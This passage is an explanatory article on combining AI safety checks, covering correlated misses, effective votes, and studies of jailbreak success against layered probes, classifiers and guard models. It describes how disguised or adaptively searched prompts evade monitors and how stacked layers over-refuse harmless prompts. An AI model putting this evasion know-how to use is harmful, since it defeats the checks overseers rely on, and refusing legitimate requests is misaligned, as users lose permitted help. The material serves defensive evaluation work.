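The last two rows of the table are identical because letting a third check settle conflicts always gives the same verdict as a majority vote of three. But the third check runs only when the first two disagree, which in this example happens on about 4% of harmless traffic. This makes it practical to use a much stronger third check. If it missed only 2% of harmful requests, the system would miss about 1.4%. As in a cascade, even a perfect third check couldn't catch the 1% of harmful requests that the other two both passed.

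Averaging the scores uses more information than counting flags, since two moderately suspicious scores can together trigger a block. Random errors also partly cancel, so the average varies less than either score and the developer can set a lower threshold without refusing more harmless requests.

To illustrate this, suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores follow a normal distribution with independent errors. If the developer sets the thresholds so that each arrangement refuses 0.1% of harmless requests, these are the miss rates:

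| Arrangement | Both checks can recognize the attack | The attack looks harmless to one check |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 54% | 54%, or 99.9% for the fooled check |
| Block if either check flags | 38% | 61% |
| Block on the average score | 12% | 83% |

Averaging the two checks' scores works much better than blocking on any flag when both checks have some evidence of the harm. Blocking on any flag is safer when one check misses the attack completely, because that check's low score would pull down the average.

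In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a rule that escalates when one check is uncertain, rather than when two disagree. They gave an activation probe two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model that acts as a second classifier.

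Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either check alone, and some settings were more accurate than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

The two checks had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of cyberattack requests disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. On requests that another model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash 20.7%. A rule that runs the second check only when the probe is uncertain can use this difference only if the probe's score falls in the middle when it is wrong. If a disguised request gets a confidently harmless score, the second check never runs. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce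 the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

### Measuring how often two checks miss the same request

The first table assumed that checks make mistakes independently, which real checks rarely do. If two checks judge the same harmful requests and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them, then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each check's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is its miss rate. Substituting these into the definition and rearranging gives the formula.

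If both checks miss 10% of harmful requests, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

If the correlation ρ between two checks' misses is 0.5, the second check provides half the benefit it would if its misses were independent of the first's. Cohen's kappa can't replace ρ because developers usually calculate kappa over all traffic, which is mostly harmless requests.

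Combining similar checks gives less protection than combining independent ones, but it also blocks fewer harmless requests. If two checks each flag 2% of harmless requests, blocking whenever either one flags a request blocks 4.0% of them when the checks' errors are independent but only 3.0% when the correlation is 0.5.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safety checks missed the same dangerous actions. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as exposing passwords or destroying data. One check was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in the text. The others were general-purpose chat models that Yang prompted to judge each action.

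| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chat models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a chat model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 for the two chat models and about zero for the rules and the chat model. Yang also converts the results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

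n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the chat models this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second model added roughly a third of an independent check. Together, the rules and the chat model were worth about 2.1 checks. Choosing chat models from different companies barely helped. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth 1.26 checks.

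These results don't prove that rules and chat models fail independently. There were few joint misses, no attacker adapted to the checks, and the actions came from the project that built the rules. On 598 risky command-line snippets from another team, each check missed more than half, and for pairs that included the rules, the misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

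Shared mistakes also limit what a developer can gain by adding more votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models label about 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For a panel of k judges with average correlation r, the number of effective votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. As the number of judges k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so even a thousand judges with this correlation r would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The study is about evaluation panels rather than safety checks, but a majority vote of similar guard models should have the same problem.

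### Seven layers around a small model

Yang's study used a fixed set of dangerous actions. Real attackers change their prompts until something works, which makes it harder to say whether two checks fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), using seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023.

They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran each attack three times. The first attack was an automated search that recombined ready-made sentences around each request. In the second, a language model rewrote the request after reading the main model's reply. Both attacks could take the defenses into account. This table shows how often each attack succeeded against one layer at a time, and how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered:

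| Layer | What it does | First attack | Second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text to which the main model assigns a low probability | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Flags unusual-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Classifies activations from an early layer of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
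| Middle probe | Classifies activations from a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes the majority outcome | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Labels the prompt and the reply | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model stopped nearly all of the first attack. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five layers made no measurable difference.

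The second attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts, so it was much less successful against the unprotected model, but it got past the guard model six times as often as the first attack did. The guard classified the first attack's added sentences as a jailbreak, while the second attack reworded the request itself to look harmless. The refusal prompt was useless against the first attack but was the strongest layer against the second. Testing only one attack would have led the researchers to the wrong conclusion about both layers.

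Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people often confuse three different questions about layered safeguards:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past two layers, using a new prompt for each layer? | Attack every layer separately | No pair overlapped measurably more than two attacks on the unprotected model |
| Do two layers miss the same prompt? | Run 800 finished attack prompts through every layer | Four of the seven layers changed almost nothing |
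| What gets past the complete system? | Attack all the layers together | Without the guard model, more than the separate tests predicted |

The study's most important control is the comparison with the unprotected model. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so two layers can appear to share a weakness when the real cause is the main model. The researchers therefore ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, starting from different random choices. Across pairs of runs, the average correlation between successes was 0.62.

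Among the 15 pairs of layers that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, which is less than the variation among the control runs. About 71% of the average correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily the unprotected model answered each request. Without this adjustment, the layers would have seemed to share a serious flaw. The overlap may have little to do with the particular layers, but the result doesn't show that they are independent.

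The formula for joint misses applies to the second question, because it requires both layers to judge the same prompt. Here, neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any of the 800 prompts, so they had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with having no safeguard. The correlation is misleading if read as a complete shared blind spot.

The middle probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their plain form but none of the prompts designed to evade it in the first attack. Those prompts scored far from its threshold, so escalating uncertain cases to a stronger check wouldn't have caught them.

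### Why separate tests were too optimistic

To predict how well a complete system would do, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the requests that had defeated every layer in the separate tests. They then attacked the real combinations:

| System | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
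| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer. All six layers together outperformed the best single layer, but by less than half the margin expected from the separate tests.

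The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance may explain much of it. The prediction counts only requests on which every separate search succeeded, and an automated search sometimes fails on a request that another run would have solved. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, so both should succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67% of requests. That is almost exactly the prediction for the first three pairs, although those pairs actually let through about as much as the unprotected model. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on separate tests would have expected more protection than the system gave.

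Chance can't explain the results for harmless prompts, because there was no search and all three runs had the same rates. When the layers were tested separately, 60% of these prompts were refused by at least one layer. The complete system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no layer had refused on its own. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change what the main model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts designed to provoke false refusals, the system refused 99.5%.

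Removing the guard model only lowered the refusal rate on the first set from 83% to 82%, but it raised the first attack's success rate from 2% to 57%. Most of the false refusals therefore came from layers that gave little protection against that attack.

The guarded models were small and old, so these rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The researchers chose Vicuna partly because it was easy to attack, since they needed enough failures to measure how the safeguards' failures overlapped. They repeated the study on Llama 2 7B, another model from 2023, which refuses more readily. On that model, the first attack succeeded on 15% of requests without safeguards and on none of 300 attempts against all seven layers. But the protected model also refused every harmless prompt, and Llama 2 left half of the matched set unanswered even without safeguards. The study covers only single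 exchanges, not long conversations or agents.

### A probe and a classifier in production

Anthropic combined just two checks around a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads the model's activations during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange also goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then calculates a weighted score:

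final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so a positive score means the check rates harm as more likely than not. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8 and the system allows it. Either score can therefore outweigh the other if it is far enough from 0, although the classifier's score can do so only when the probe has escalated the exchange.

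Before building this system, Anthropic compared the possible combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak its models. Combining the Haiku-based classifier with another external classifier about a third of its size helped only a little. Combining it with a probe helped much more and gave the lowest attack success rate. Anthropic chose the weights for this comparison using the same exchanges it tested on, but equal weights worked almost as well, so the overlap probably didn't affect the result much.

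The researchers also compared how the checks ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than the two external classifiers' rankings matched each other, even though all three were trained on similar examples.

This is probably because the external classifiers are both language models that read the same text, so a disguise that confuses one may confuse the other. The probe instead uses what the main model has already computed, and the main model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer. The comparison of rankings is only indirect evidence about joint misses, but the lower attack success rate shows that the combination caught attacks that each check missed on its own.

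In the December 2025 shadow run, the probe escalated only about 5.5% of traffic. This is how the complete system compares with the earlier ones:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
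| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The system saves a great deal of compute because the probe uses almost none and the classifier reads so little traffic. The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If the system had been as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding one or none. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries.

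No tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the new system refused slightly more live traffic than the earlier cascade.

### Why the two studies reach such different results

One system let through 57% of harmful requests after losing its best layer, and the other had a single serious failure in 198,000 attempts. The two numbers measure very different things:

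| | Alotaibi and Ahmed | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Vicuna 7B, repeated with Llama 2 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attacker | Automated search with knowledge of each defense | Paid testers with API access |
| What counts as success | A harmful answer to one request | Detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions |
| How the rate is calculated | Per request, after trying many prompts | Per query sent |
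| Harmless test material | Prompts that resemble the harmful ones | Live traffic |
| Combination rule | Any layer can block | Weighted score after escalation |

The first study typically tried about 720 candidate prompts for each request and counted the whole search as one attempt. Anthropic counted every query, including failed attempts by people still developing an attack. It also set a much higher standard for success, requiring a jailbreak to work across several questions and produce detailed answers.

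That standard is reasonable for weapons development, because a vague or mistaken answer may be of little use. Disguises can make answers much worse. Anthropic tested two attacks of a kind that had evaded its older classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Even when an attack gets past every check, the checks may have forced the attacker to use a disguise that makes the model less helpful. But a developer worried about a single harmful sentence would need a stricter definition of failure.

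The probes also differed in quality. Anthropic's probe used activations from every layer of the model and followed the exchange as the model wrote its reply. By itself, it did almost as well as the Haiku-based classifier on the 7,000 exchanges. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes each used one layer and judged only the prompt. A second check adds little if it misses nearly all the attacks that get past the first, even if the two checks have very different designs.

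Access probably mattered too. The automated search could test each prompt against the small model's probes and rank any prompt the probes flagged below every prompt they passed. Anthropic's testers worked through the API, where it is harder to learn what would change a probe's score. Anthropic compared the probe with other checks on a fixed collection of attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the probe would perform against a search that could read its scores.

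Much of the difference in false refusals comes from the harmless prompts used to measure them. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of their filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the middle probe's refusal rate reached 26% on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Anthropic's 0.05% is an average for all users, and most of its live traffic has nothing to do with weapons. A biologist could have a much higher refusal rate that the average wouldn't reveal.

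### Design choices and their costs

When a system already has several similar checks, a different kind of check can be more useful than a more accurate one. Yang took every group of three from four chat models and added either the rules or the fourth model. If only outright blocks count as catches, the rules caught another 17 to 28 of the 560 dangerous actions, depending on the group, while the fourth model caught another 0 to 13.

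However, hand-written rules catch only dangers their developers anticipated. Yang's rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and other areas the rules didn't cover. Adding rules for cloud services cut their overall miss rate by 20%, but the complete system caught nothing new, because the chat models were already catching those actions. Developers therefore have to test what a check adds to the system, because its accuracy alone is a poor guide.

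Escalation works only if someone or something can resolve the escalated cases. One of Yang's chat models flagged 47 dangerous actions for human review. That model missed 1.4% of the actions if a review counts as a catch, the best result of the four, and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions, always in favor of the model that flagged the most actions for review. A company without enough reviewers has to decide whether to block or allow the cases that go unreviewed, and the miss rate it reports should reflect that choice.

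The evidence supports averaging scores when each check is strong and the checks use different information. The developer can also let either check block an exchange alone when its score is extreme, which protects against a blind spot in the other. The upper threshold in Google's design does this for the probe. This adds some false refusals, since a check can give a harmless exchange an extreme score. It also requires both checks to run on the same exchanges, which reduces the savings from a cascade.

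Developers should consider removing layers that refuse many harmless requests and stop few attacks, but only after testing several kinds of attack. Removing the refusal prompt from the seven-layer system would have looked like an obvious improvement after the first attack but a mistake after the second. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, note that earlier comparisons also found no defense that was best against every attack. Luo and Han choose combinations of defenses by weighing attack success, the model's usefulness and the memory each defense needs.

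Even a carefully tested system can disrupt legitimate work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its added checks might stop tasks that didn't appear related to cybersecurity, or long-running agents. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust the checks later.

Developers have to attack the complete system as customers will use it. While building its classifiers, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound. Tests of individual checks wouldn't find such bugs. Testing the whole system is expensive, with rewards of up to $35,000 in Anthropic's program, and a developer has to repeat at least part of it after changing the main model.
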